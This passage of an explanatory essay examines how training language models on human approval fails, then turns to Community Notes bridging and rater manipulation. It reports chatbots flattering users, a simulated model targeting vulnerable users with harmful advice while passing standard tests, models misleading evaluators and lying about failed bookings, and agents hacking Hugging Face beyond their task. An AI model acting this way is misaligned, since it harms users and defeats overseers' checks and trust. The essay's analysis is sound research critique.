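Participants then rated how right they had been, how willing they were to make amends and how good the advice was, on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with flattering advice than with critical advice, as estimated by regression:

| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to make amends | Quality of advice |
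|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, varying source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People thought more highly of advice that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Those who got flattering advice also trusted the adviser more and were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. Among participants who wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

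People thought less of the advice when they believed it came from an AI system, but that belief didn't significantly change the advice's effect on their judgment of the conflict. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". Developers therefore can't reliably catch flattery by asking users to rate honesty instead of overall quality.

The experiments had no neutral advice for comparison, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often took attempts at neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct. The researchers measured people's intentions but didn't check whether anyone later made up with the other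 person.

The same paper measured how common flattery was in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the author's behaviour 51% of the time on average. The researchers had selected only posts with that verdict, so the forum's own endorsement rate was zero by design. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal acts.

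### Harm that most users never see

If a chatbot had to give everyone the same answer, sensible users could outvote those who reward bad advice. Suppose 98% of users give a thumbs-up to sound advice 80% of the time and to harmful encouragement 20% of the time. The other 2% approve of sound advice 30% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. Giving everyone sound advice would then get 79% approval, and giving everyone harmful encouragement would get 21%.

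But if the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, it can get 80.2% by giving sound advice to the 98% and harmful encouragement to the other 2%. The sensible majority no longer protects anyone else, because its ratings apply only to its own conversations.

Williams and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation. They trained a small language model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users who discussed personal problems with it. Another language model supplied the users' feedback. Most users rewarded sound advice, but some were easily led and rewarded the model for encouraging behaviour that hurt them. Even when only 2% of users were easily led, the model learned to recognise them from information about their background and encouraged the harmful behaviour, while behaving normally with the others.

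Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. In the version with 2% susceptible users, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Reading a few conversations might not reveal the problem either. A tester who picks 30 at random has a 55% chance of seeing none from the susceptible 2%. A tester who writes his own questions may never include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

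The users were simulated, and the researchers decided how the susceptible ones would respond, so the experiment can't show how common such users are or how easily a model would identify them in practice. Williams and colleagues reply that their concern holds even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful answers in this way. Harmful behaviour also increased when they trained other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

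Paid raters are harder to target individually than a chatbot's own users, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer. It can still learn to exploit weaknesses that many raters share. Replacing paid raters with users would make the raters more representative, but it would also make it easier for training to produce behaviour aimed at particular people.

### Preference collapse

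Training can also distort a perfectly accurate measure of raters' preferences. Suppose 51% of raters prefer answer A, 49% prefer B, and the reward model predicts exactly this split. It then scores A slightly higher, so without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the chatbot gets the highest score by always giving A. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for cases where optimisation leaves the minority's preference with virtually no influence.

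The penalty prevents a complete collapse but doesn't generally reproduce the raters' split. If 70% of raters prefer A, the reward model gives A a lead of ln(7/3), or 0.85 points. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the trained model gives A with probability

0.7^(1/β) / (0.7^(1/β) + 0.3^(1/β))

Let β be the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model. If 70% of raters prefer answer A and the starting model gives A half the time, the trained model gives A 70% of the time when β is 1, 84% when β is 0.5, and 99.98% when β is 0.1. Setting β to 1 matches the raters' preferences only if the starting model is balanced. If the starting model gave A 10% of the time, the trained model would give it 21% of the time, because the penalty pulls the result toward the starting model's habits.

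Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a term that rewards variety. Training then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − log π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The best result gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, which is 70% for A and 30% for B whatever the starting model did. In tests on two language models, an adapted version of this method reduced a measure of the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model's preferences by about 29% and 41%. The tests didn't check whether the reward model matched real people's preferences.

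Matching the raters' split isn't always desirable. On a question of fact, such as what the levy costs, a chatbot should give the correct figure every time, even if some raters believe a wrong one. When residents ask whether to vote for the levy, matching the split would have the same drawback as a maximal lottery, because a resident who asks once would see only one side. The developer could instead train the chatbot to tell everyone how opinion is divided. Preference collapse breaks premise 6 when the designers wanted the signal to represent the whole range of opinion, but not when they wanted the most popular answer.

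### Alternatives to immediate approval

Expert raters could replace some of the users' feedback. An expert who judges advice about someone else's quarrel has no pride at stake. OpenAI's testers also noticed that something was wrong when its other tests looked good. But Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead paid evaluators on factual and coding questions. A model that becomes more convincing without becoming more accurate can fool an expert too, especially one who has only a few minutes to check each answer.

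Developers can also write down principles for the model to follow. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but that didn't prevent the GPT-4o episode. The company wasn't testing for sycophancy before launches.

Enforcing principles during training may work better. Williams and colleagues had another AI model filter harmful conversations out of the training data, and one version of this filter followed a written set of principles. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In a simulated booking service, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Mixing in standard safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful advice. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, so a developer who relied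 on those scores would have thought the problem was getting better.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a change to the training method that prevents the model from agreeing with users' stated views more often than it did before training on feedback. Among the models that meet this condition, the method chooses the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. However, a model that already flattered people before this training could continue to do so.

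Another idea is to ask for ratings later. After a month, the resident might know whether her letter persuaded the council, so her rating would be a better measure of the advice. OpenAI promised in its first account to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not explain in either account how it would measure this. Waiting may not help in a personal quarrel, because someone who never apologised because a chatbot took her side may be just as sure a month later that she was right. Repeated use is no better as a measure, since flattery made Cheng and colleagues' participants more inclined to return.

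Satisfaction could stay high for even longer if the assistant changes what its user values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe a "trust trap" in a mathematical model of people and their personal assistants. In their model, the probability that someone uses her assistant is

e^(−γd²)

where d is the distance between her values and the assistant's picture of them, and γ sets how quickly use falls as that distance grows. If the two drift together, d stays small and she keeps using the assistant, even if her values suit her circumstances less and less. The trap follows directly from assuming that use depends only on d. A real user might notice that her life was going badly and stop.

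A developer could try to measure the benefit directly, for example by checking whether people who asked about a conflict later made up with the other person. But someone has to decide which outcomes count as benefits, and making up with an abusive partner may not be one. If the developer then trains the model to produce reconciliations, it may urge people to apologise when they have done nothing wrong. The developer can reduce this risk by using the measure only to test finished models. Choosing the model with the highest reconciliation rate out of ten still favours any that achieve a high rate by bad means, but much less strongly than training on that rate would.

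### Has flattery fallen?

OpenAI said GPT-5, released in August 2025, included changes to reduce sycophancy. But the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark that tests how models respond to requests for personal advice.

A model can improve on one measure of flattery without improving on another. Many tests count how often a model agrees with a user's false statement, such as "Nice is the capital of France." These tests can miss the flattery that Cheng and colleagues studied. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, it has flattered her by contradicting her.

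The *Science* paper appeared in March 2026, but the 11 models it tested included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, both released in 2024. Together with the GPT-5 result, the paper shows that flattery was widespread and persisted after at least one deliberate attempt to reduce it. It doesn't show whether models released later in 2026 flatter people less. Testing each new model on the same 2,000 Reddit posts would show this, as long as no developer had trained on them.

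## When each person is satisfied and the group is worse off

Premise 7 is that what is good in each exchange is good for everyone together. It can fail even when the other six premises hold.

Suppose 100 residents of the town each ask a chatbot to write to the council about a problem in their street. The chatbot writes long, urgent letters, because these get a quicker reply, and each letter is worth 3 points to the resident who sends it. But one clerk answers all the letters, so each one makes the other 99 residents wait slightly longer, which costs each of them 0.05 points. Every resident honestly gives her own letter a good rating. She also bears the cost of the other 99 letters, so overall she gets

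3 − 99 × 0.05 = −1.95

and would have been better off if the chatbot hadn't written any letters.

She can't solve this by being the only one who sends no letter, because she would give up her 3 points and the other 99 letters would still leave her at −4.95. Economists call this a social dilemma, because each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off when they all make it.

The result depends on the size of the group. In a group of 50, the same letters would leave everyone 0.55 points better off, and the gain would disappear at 61 people. The loss can also go unnoticed while the chatbot spreads. When ten of the 100 residents use it, each of them is 2.55 points ahead and each of the others has lost only half a point. Each letter already loses the town 4.95 points and gains it only 3, but the users don't end up worse off until 62 residents use the chatbot. A developer who asked ten volunteers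 how they liked it after a trial would therefore think it a success.

A better rule for combining ratings wouldn't help. Majority cycles and overlooked minorities arise because people want different things, but these residents all want the same thing and give the same ratings. Majority voting, the Borda rule and Nash learning would all choose the letters, because none of the ratings includes the harm to other people. If the residents voted on whether the chatbot should write such letters for everyone or for no one, all 100 would vote for no one, and any of these rules would produce that result. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the chatbot is directly aligned with each of the 100 residents but isn't socially aligned.

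The people a system harms might not be its users. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues liked flattering advice that made them less willing to apologise, but the other person in the quarrel did not get to rate the advice.

### A separate model for each person

Many of the difficulties with premises 3, 4 and 5 arise because one model has to serve everybody. A personalised model learns from one user's feedback and responds only to her. The developer doesn't need a standard for the whole population or a rule for reaching one. Her ratings have to represent only her, and since they don't affect anyone else's model, she has little reason to exaggerate. This makes personalised models a particularly clean test of premise 7.

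*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on pooled ratings serves an average user who may not exist. A model that follows the majority on directness, formality and detail may suit few people on all three. If 40% of people are in the minority on each, and their views on the three are unrelated, 78% are in the minority on at least one. Gârbacea cites results in which personalised models beat ordinary ones by 15–30% on LaMP, a personalisation benchmark. She also notes that a single graphics processor can now serve thousands of small add-ons that adapt a shared model to different users.

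She considers the objection that most people are already happy with ordinary chatbots, and replies that these people have nothing to compare them with. Another objection is that nobody could hold billions of different models to a common standard, so she would let style and emphasis vary but keep the same rules on accuracy and safety for everyone.

Critics also worry that a system with a detailed picture of its users could manipulate them. Gârbacea answers that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is also manipulation. This reply is weak, because an unwelcome tone does much less damage than advice aimed at a person's weaknesses, the kind of advice Williams and colleagues' model learned to give. But she takes the danger seriously, and wants users to be able to inspect, correct and delete what a system has learned about them.

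Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement because people with minority tastes get better service and nobody gets worse service. That is true if each person's welfare depends only on the answers she gets. Suppose a personalised letter is worth 3.5 points to its sender but, because it is more effective, lowers every other resident's welfare by 0.06 points. Ratings go up, but each resident now has a net loss of 2.44 points instead of 1.95.

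Her proposal requires behaviour with external effects, such as spreading misinformation or harming third parties, to follow the same standard for everyone. Style, tone and length can vary because they mainly affect the user. But here the length and tone of the letters cause the harm, and a reviewer who read only one letter would consider them safe to personalise. Treating everyone alike isn't enough either, because 100 identical long letters would keep the clerk just as busy.

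### Externalities through a shared model

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) formalize a different kind of externality, the effect of one person's training data on other people who use the same model. They measure Cara's effect on Ben by comparing his welfare under a model trained on everyone's data with his welfare under a model trained without hers.

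They simplify this calculation by summarising each model as a short list of numbers, which they call its impact. Each number measures how strongly the model's choices favour one feature of an answer, compared with choosing at random. To get a person's welfare, they multiply each number by the weight she gives that feature and add up the results. This assumes that the value a person places on an answer is the weighted sum of its features.

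For example, suppose a model's impact is 0.3 for supporting the bus levy and 0.2 for friendliness. Ann gives these features weights of 1 and 2, so her welfare is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Ben dislikes the levy and gives the same features weights of −1 and 1, so his welfare is −0.1, slightly worse than if the model chose answers at random. If the developer leaves out Cara's data, the impact changes to 0.1 and 0.25. Ann's welfare falls to 0.6 and Ben's rises to 0.15. Cara's data therefore raises Ann's welfare by 0.1 and lowers Ben's by 0.25.

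Wojtowicz and colleagues also ask how total welfare changes when a developer gives slightly more weight to one rater's answer to one question. Ordinary training guarantees only that these changes average out to zero over all the training data, so some comparisons may deserve more weight and others less. If the developer had chosen the weights that maximise welfare, no such adjustment would change total welfare.

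They applied this approach to the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Ordinary training and the model that maximised total welfare each left some of these people worse off than random answers would have. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum for everyone's welfare and giving extra weight to anyone who would fall below it. This lowers average welfare, and most of the reduction comes from protecting a few people. Including one of them therefore has a large negative effect on everyone else, although she is one of the people the rule protects.

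Giving each person her own model reduces all these externalities to zero, because nobody's data then affects anyone else's model. Each of the 100 residents would still lose 1.95 points. Wojtowicz and colleagues' mathematics could in principle include that loss, since it measures a person's welfare over all the answers a model gives, not just those she receives. But the developer would need data on what each resident thinks of the letters sent by the other 99, which ordinary ratings don't include.

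### What Twitter's ranking favoured

Social networks personalised what people saw long before chatbots did. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's algorithm chose posts by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger or otherwise engage. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

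The tweets chosen by the algorithm were angrier than the latest tweets by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger follows a bell curve, the average tweet it chose was angrier than about 68% of the latest tweets. The political tweets it chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Reading them made people feel worse about the other party, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own.

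Users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose, so engagement was a poor measure of what they wanted. Part of the problem was therefore a failure of premise 6, even though this looks like a case where each user is satisfied and the public suffers.

Milli and colleagues also built each user a timeline of the tweets she said she valued most, which is a better test of premise 7. This timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's, so giving users what they said they wanted would have reduced much of the harm. But it may also have shown people more posts that agreed with their views. Each voter in a town may be content to read only her own side, but if everyone does this, the voters may find it harder to settle anything together. The study couldn't measure this effect because it recorded each person's reactions to individual tweets, not what happened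 between people afterwards.

### Stories that grow alike

Nobody can judge the variety of a collection from one item. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an online experiment in which some people writing short stories could get ideas from a language model. Readers found the stories written with these ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer benefits while the range of new stories narrows.

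Suppose a story written with AI is worth 7 points to a reader and one written without it is worth 6, but either is worth 3 points less if she has already read a story with the same plot. People writing without AI draw on 100 plots, while those using AI draw on only five, and every plot is equally likely. A reader who sees one story is better off with AI, so raters who judge one story each would always rate the AI-assisted stories higher. But a reader who sees 20 stories gets an average of about 4.7 points from each if the writers used AI and 5.7 if they didn't, because about 15 of the AI-assisted stories repeat a plot.

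The experiment is from 2024, and newer models may offer more varied ideas, but later reviews still treat the problem as current. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation* concludes that AI can improve the overall quality of workers' output while making it less diverse. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind* stresses that the effect depends on how people use AI, including how much they rely on its output. Gârbacea cites research in which prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Each author may be happy with a balanced essay, but public debate is less useful to everyone when fewer people take a position.

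A developer could avoid much of the repetition by having the model give different writers different ideas. The model would have to choose ideas for all the writers together. Training it to give each writer the idea that raters like best would push it toward repetition.

### Competing for an audience

Sellers, candidates and influencers compete for attention, so a model that helps one of them can hurt the others and the audience too. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated audiences in these three roles. Success came with more misconduct in each:

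| Setting | Gain | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. But the percentages don't show how common the misconduct was. An increase of 188.6% could mean disinformation rose from 1% of posts to 2.9%, or from 10% to 29%. The audiences were also simulated, and real customers or voters might be harder to fool, or might punish a liar once they found out.

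This is partly the familiar problem that people sometimes approve of things that aren't true, but competition makes it worse. Suppose two candidates are tied, and one gains two percentage points by using such a model. If the other then does the same, they are tied again, but voters now get disinformation from both. Neither candidate can stop alone without falling behind, so each has good reason to be pleased with the model, even though neither is better off and voters are worse informed.

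### Groups of aligned agents

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, increasingly deal with one another as well as with people. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which agents negotiate medical aid after an earthquake for a charity, two governments and a logistics company. The charity wants aid to go where people need it most, each government wants to help its own citizens first, and the company wants to keep costs down. Even if every agent serves its client faithfully, the group could still send the aid to the wrong places.

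De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested whether agents influence one another even without conflicting goals. They ran simulations with groups of agents, typically 50 copies of the same language model, each supporting one of two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw what all the others supported and chose an opinion. Agents had no memory and gave no reasons. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion usually fitted the formula

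P = ½ · (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

Here m is the share of agents who support the first opinion minus the share who support the second. The number β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and h measures the agent's own leaning toward the first opinion. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. If the group is evenly split, an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time. If 90% of the group supports the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only 8% of the time. A group that starts at 90% tends to settle at about 94% support for the second opinion, even though most of its members would choose the first in an evenly split group. If h were above about 0.27, the agents' own leaning would outweigh the majority's influence, and the group would drift back to the first opinion.

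One pair was gender self-identification against biological sex classification. Agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B settled on self-identification when they began evenly split, but almost always on biological sex when 90% of them began with that view. Between renewable energy and fossil fuels, they always settled on renewable energy. Agents could get stuck on more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma, about 60% with a light version of Gemini and about 30% with a light version of GPT-5.

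Outsiders can exploit this. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50, the group switched sides and didn't switch back after the 35 left. For some pairs, outsiders numbering less than 10% of the group were enough.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. The group's opinion need not be harmful or contrary to human values, and a few of the pairs were as trivial as pizza against pasta. Real agents can also exchange arguments and check facts. But the experiment shows that developers can't predict what a group will do by testing its members one at a time, which is how they usually check whether a model is aligned.

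Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that "alignment does not generally compose". He gives a real-world example in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but continued. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". This is consistent with conformity, but one remark doesn't show that the agent would have stopped if it had been alone, and these agents may not have been well aligned to begin with.

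### Asking raters about society

A developer could respond by asking raters about an answer's social effects as well as its quality. This can work when the effect is on the raters themselves. Milli and colleagues asked people how tweets made them feel about the other party, and their answers revealed a harm that their clicks had not shown. But the average effect was small, and the researchers needed hundreds of people and a second set of tweets to detect it.

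Someone who rates a single letter to the council has much less information. The letter's harm to each of the other residents is one-sixtieth of its benefit to the sender, which is too small to change a rating on a seven-point scale. The rater also can't tell from the letter how many other people are sending one, even though the same text leaves a group of 50 better off and a group of 100 worse off.

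More information would help raters. The developer could show them 20 stories at once, or tell them how many residents will send letters and how long the clerk needs for each. But raters would then be forecasting what happens at the council's office, and the clerk could probably do that better. The developer could use a scoring rule to pay for forecasts based on how closely they match residents' actual waits. He would still need to ask people how much the wait matters to them.

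Even a rater who sees the whole effect may have no reason to report it. If a resident marks down her own letter and the chatbot stops writing it, she loses 3 points, while other people gain 4.95 between them. To mark it down, she would have to act from what Sen calls commitment. The developer can remove this conflict by asking residents whether the chatbot should write such letters for everyone or for no one. She gains 1.95 points if the answer is no one, so even a selfish resident has a reason to vote that way.

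This works because the residents are all alike. If 90 people use the chatbot and the harm falls mainly on ten who don't, the 90 may honestly and correctly say that the letters are good for them. Asking residents about the policy then brings back the disagreements that personalised models were supposed to avoid.

### Judging an answer as a policy

Developers can also build this kind of question into a model's instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes the people Claude acts for from third parties whose interests it should still consider. For example, when Claude negotiates for someone, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which way of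 responding would be best overall.

This treats an answer as a policy, and it is well suited to requests that are harmless from most people and dangerous from a few. Nobody asking for a letter means any harm, so the result depends on which effects Claude counts. If it counts only each letter's benefit to its sender, it will find 100 benefits of 3 points and write all the letters. It will see the loss only if it also counts the effects on the other residents, which requires knowing roughly how many people are asking and that one clerk has to answer them.

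A developer is in a better position to find this out, because he can see how many people use the system. But the usual A/B test would mislead him. Suppose he gives the chatbot to 50 of the 100 residents, chosen at random. Each user ends up 0.55 points ahead, and each of the others loses 2.5 points because of the letters. In the test, users do 3.05 points better than the others, even though giving the chatbot to everyone would leave each resident 1.95 points worse off.

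He could instead offer the chatbot to everyone in some towns and no one in others, and compare the towns. This would reveal the loss of 1.95 points, as long as the harm stays within each town. If the letters went to a national office, they would also slow replies to people in the towns without the chatbot, and the comparison would miss much of the harm.

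## Mechanisms that reward agreement across a group

The usual training method collects people's private judgments, then applies a rule to resolve disagreements. Some designs aim for a group judgment from the start. Bridging gives weight to approval from people who usually disagree, and deliberation lets people respond to one another before they vote. Both supply the target that premise 3 needs, which is something like an overlapping consensus for bridging and the result of a fair procedure for deliberation.

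The largest test of bridging is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to the public only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. Meta has built a version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads on the same open-source code.

### How bridging scores a note

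Twitter, as X was then called, started the programme in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. It first used a simple threshold, under which 84% of a note's ratings had to be "helpful". A large group of like-minded people could meet that threshold without anyone else's support. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced it, which predicts each rating with the formula

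rating = μ + h + i + f · g

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". μ is a baseline for all ratings, and h is the rater's leniency. The rater's viewpoint is f and the note's viewpoint is g, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The note's score is i, its own helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. The algorithm infers viewpoints from which raters tend to agree with each other, without data on anyone's politics.

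Suppose a post claims that the town's bus levy will cost every home $1,200. Two notes correct the figure to $120. One calls the post's author a liar paid by car dealers, and the other links to the council's budget. The same 100 people rate both notes. They are 80 supporters of the levy, each with a viewpoint of 1, and 20 opponents, each with a viewpoint of −1. All are equally lenient, so h is zero, and μ is 0.2.

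| | Supporters who find it helpful | Opponents who find it helpful | Total | Note's viewpoint (g) | Helpfulness (i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry note | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Plain note | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0 | 0.6 |

For the angry note, the formula has to give 1 for supporters (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5) and 0 for opponents (0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5). The plain note needs no viewpoint term, because both sides like it equally. A note must score at least 0.4 for helpfulness, so X would publish only the plain one, although both have 80% support.

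If no opponent had rated the angry note, the ratings alone couldn't show whether supporters liked it for its helpfulness or its viewpoint. The algorithm therefore penalises large values when it fits the formula, and the original version penalised the helpfulness value five times as heavily as the viewpoint value. If 100 supporters and nobody else found the note helpful, it would score only about 0.13.

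This partly repairs premise 4, because the score distinguishes broad approval from the approval of one large camp, which a standard reward model doesn't do. It also makes premise 5 less demanding. Supporters outnumber opponents four to one among these raters, but another thousand supporters couldn't get the angry note published. However, the formula corrects for only one divide, so if all the raters on both sides own cars, it does nothing for people who don't.

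Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the method in surveys of Twitter users. In one survey of 7,387 people, those who saw notes chosen by bridging algorithms were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than those who saw no note. Notes chosen by the 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%. Republicans also found the bridging notes more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods by about ten percentage points, and Democrats did by three. In a later, larger survey, notes that the final algorithm scored highly reduced agreement by about 26%.

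### Standing for those who match the verdict

The algorithm also filters its raters. The original version assigned every note a provisional verdict, then excluded anyone who had matched fewer than 66% of these verdicts. Only early ratings counted towards this test, so that people couldn't copy a verdict they had already seen. This test and a similar one for people who wrote notes together removed about half of the raters.

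In September 2022, Twitter gave contributors a more visible incentive to match a note's eventual verdict. They now gain standing when their ratings agree with it and lose standing when they don't, and newcomers need a minimum standing before they can write notes. Writers lose the right to submit more notes if at least three of their last five end up rated "not helpful".

Scoring raters on X's Community Notes by whether they match the final verdict can reward them for predicting that verdict instead of giving their own views, as paying people to vote with the majority can. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found signs of this in X's public data. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% before October 2022 to 36.2% afterwards. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note's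 viewpoint matched their own fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

Less partisan ratings could be a good sign, but other things changed at the same time. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, and the programme opened worldwide in December (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims*, 2026). Alimohammadi and colleagues found that established raters' viewpoints shifted slightly more than those of people who joined after the change. This suggests that new arrivals don't explain the whole effect, but it can't separate the effect of the new incentive from that of the new owner.

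One proposal is to give more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable once the algorithm has allowed for their leniency and viewpoint. A rater who often disagreed with the majority would keep her influence if she did so consistently. On X's data, this method predicted unseen ratings better than the existing one. But a rater who approves every note from her own side without reading it is also predictable, so consistency doesn't prove that a rater is careful.

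### Late notes and missing notes

In 2025, Meta asked its Oversight Board, which it funds to review its moderation decisions, how to choose which countries to leave out when it expands its own version of Community Notes. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, questions whether notes can do much about harmful misinformation, because so few appear, and those few appear late. Most of the report's figures come from research on X, since Meta's data were limited.

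According to one study the Board cites, X published only 8.3% of proposed notes between January 2021 and January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. In another study, the average was 65.7 hours after the original post. Meta reported publishing about 6% of proposed notes. Delay matters because people share most posts soon after they appear. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts got about 50% fewer reposts if a note arrived within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it arrived after about 48 hours.

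On X, 74% of the misleading posts for which someone had proposed an accurate note never displayed it. This is more worrying than a low publication rate, since many notes may deserve to fail. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that raters reached a verdict on 11.5% of notes, and that some of the rest never received the five ratings needed for one. Other notes had plenty of readers but no verdict because those readers disagreed.

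The Board also describes the 2024 riots that followed a stabbing in Southport, England. At the height of the riots, five prominent accounts that spread false information shared 1,060 posts, and one of these posts received a note. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match for AI disinformation* compares the notes with professional fact-checking. Meta published about 900 notes in the program's first six months in the United States, while fact-checking led to labels on about 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union over the same period. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one fact-check can label many posts.

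The Board wants Meta to keep the programme out of countries in crisis, countries with a history of organised disinformation, and repressive countries where it can't protect contributors. It also asked Meta to share its criteria for expansion every six months. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026) says the company is implementing this recommendation "in part". By September, Meta had begun testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*.

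### A minority that can block a note

A rule that requires support from both sides also lets either side block a note. In the levy example, opponents make up only a fifth of the raters but influence the score as much as supporters do. Suppose 21 more people, whose past ratings resemble the opponents', all rate the plain note "not helpful". They would make up only 17% of all raters, but approval on that side would fall from 80% to 39%, the helpfulness score would fall to just under 0.4, and the note would disappear.

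In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied such attacks by simulating 10,750 people rating 20,000 notes and running X's code on the ratings. Some raters were honest unless a note was good enough to publish, in which case they rated it as if it were unhelpful. When about 12% of raters always did this, the system published only unhelpful notes.

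Below that level, the test that removes unreliable raters worked well. Above it, the bad raters changed so many verdicts that disagreeing with the verdict no longer identified them. A system that gives raters more standing for matching the verdict can therefore protect itself from a small group of manipulators but help a slightly larger one.

Even when every simulated rater was honest, the algorithm left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished under all the realistic conditions that Truong and colleagues tried. It missed only 1.3% when everyone rated every note, so much of the problem seems to come from having too few ratings of each note. The simulations can't measure how many bad raters X has. Meta told the Oversight Board that it hadn't detected any coordinated manipulation of its programme, but the Board wasn't convinced that Meta's safeguards would be enough.

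### Does agreement track truth?

There is a good argument that agreement across a divide is evidence of truth. People on each side make mistakes that suit their side, and the other side rarely accepts those mistakes. If levy supporters and opponents both accept a figure, their views on the levy probably aren't the reason. This argument relies on a version of the jury theorem's requirement that judges' errors be independent.

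The argument doesn't cover errors that both sides share. The Oversight Board warns that two large groups that disagree about most things may share a prejudice against a minority, and that this prejudice could be the "bridge" that gets a harmful note published. South Asian organisations gave the Board some evidence of this from Community Notes in India, although the Board says it is hard to know how far the examples generalise. The minority's objections would have little effect if few of its members rate notes, or if the algorithm's single viewpoint scale measures some other divide.

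The argument also doesn't help with truths that one side rejects. In the levy example, suppose 95% of supporters but only 20% of opponents find a correct note helpful. That note scores 0.375 and stays hidden. A mistaken note that 70% of each side finds helpful scores 0.5 and appears.

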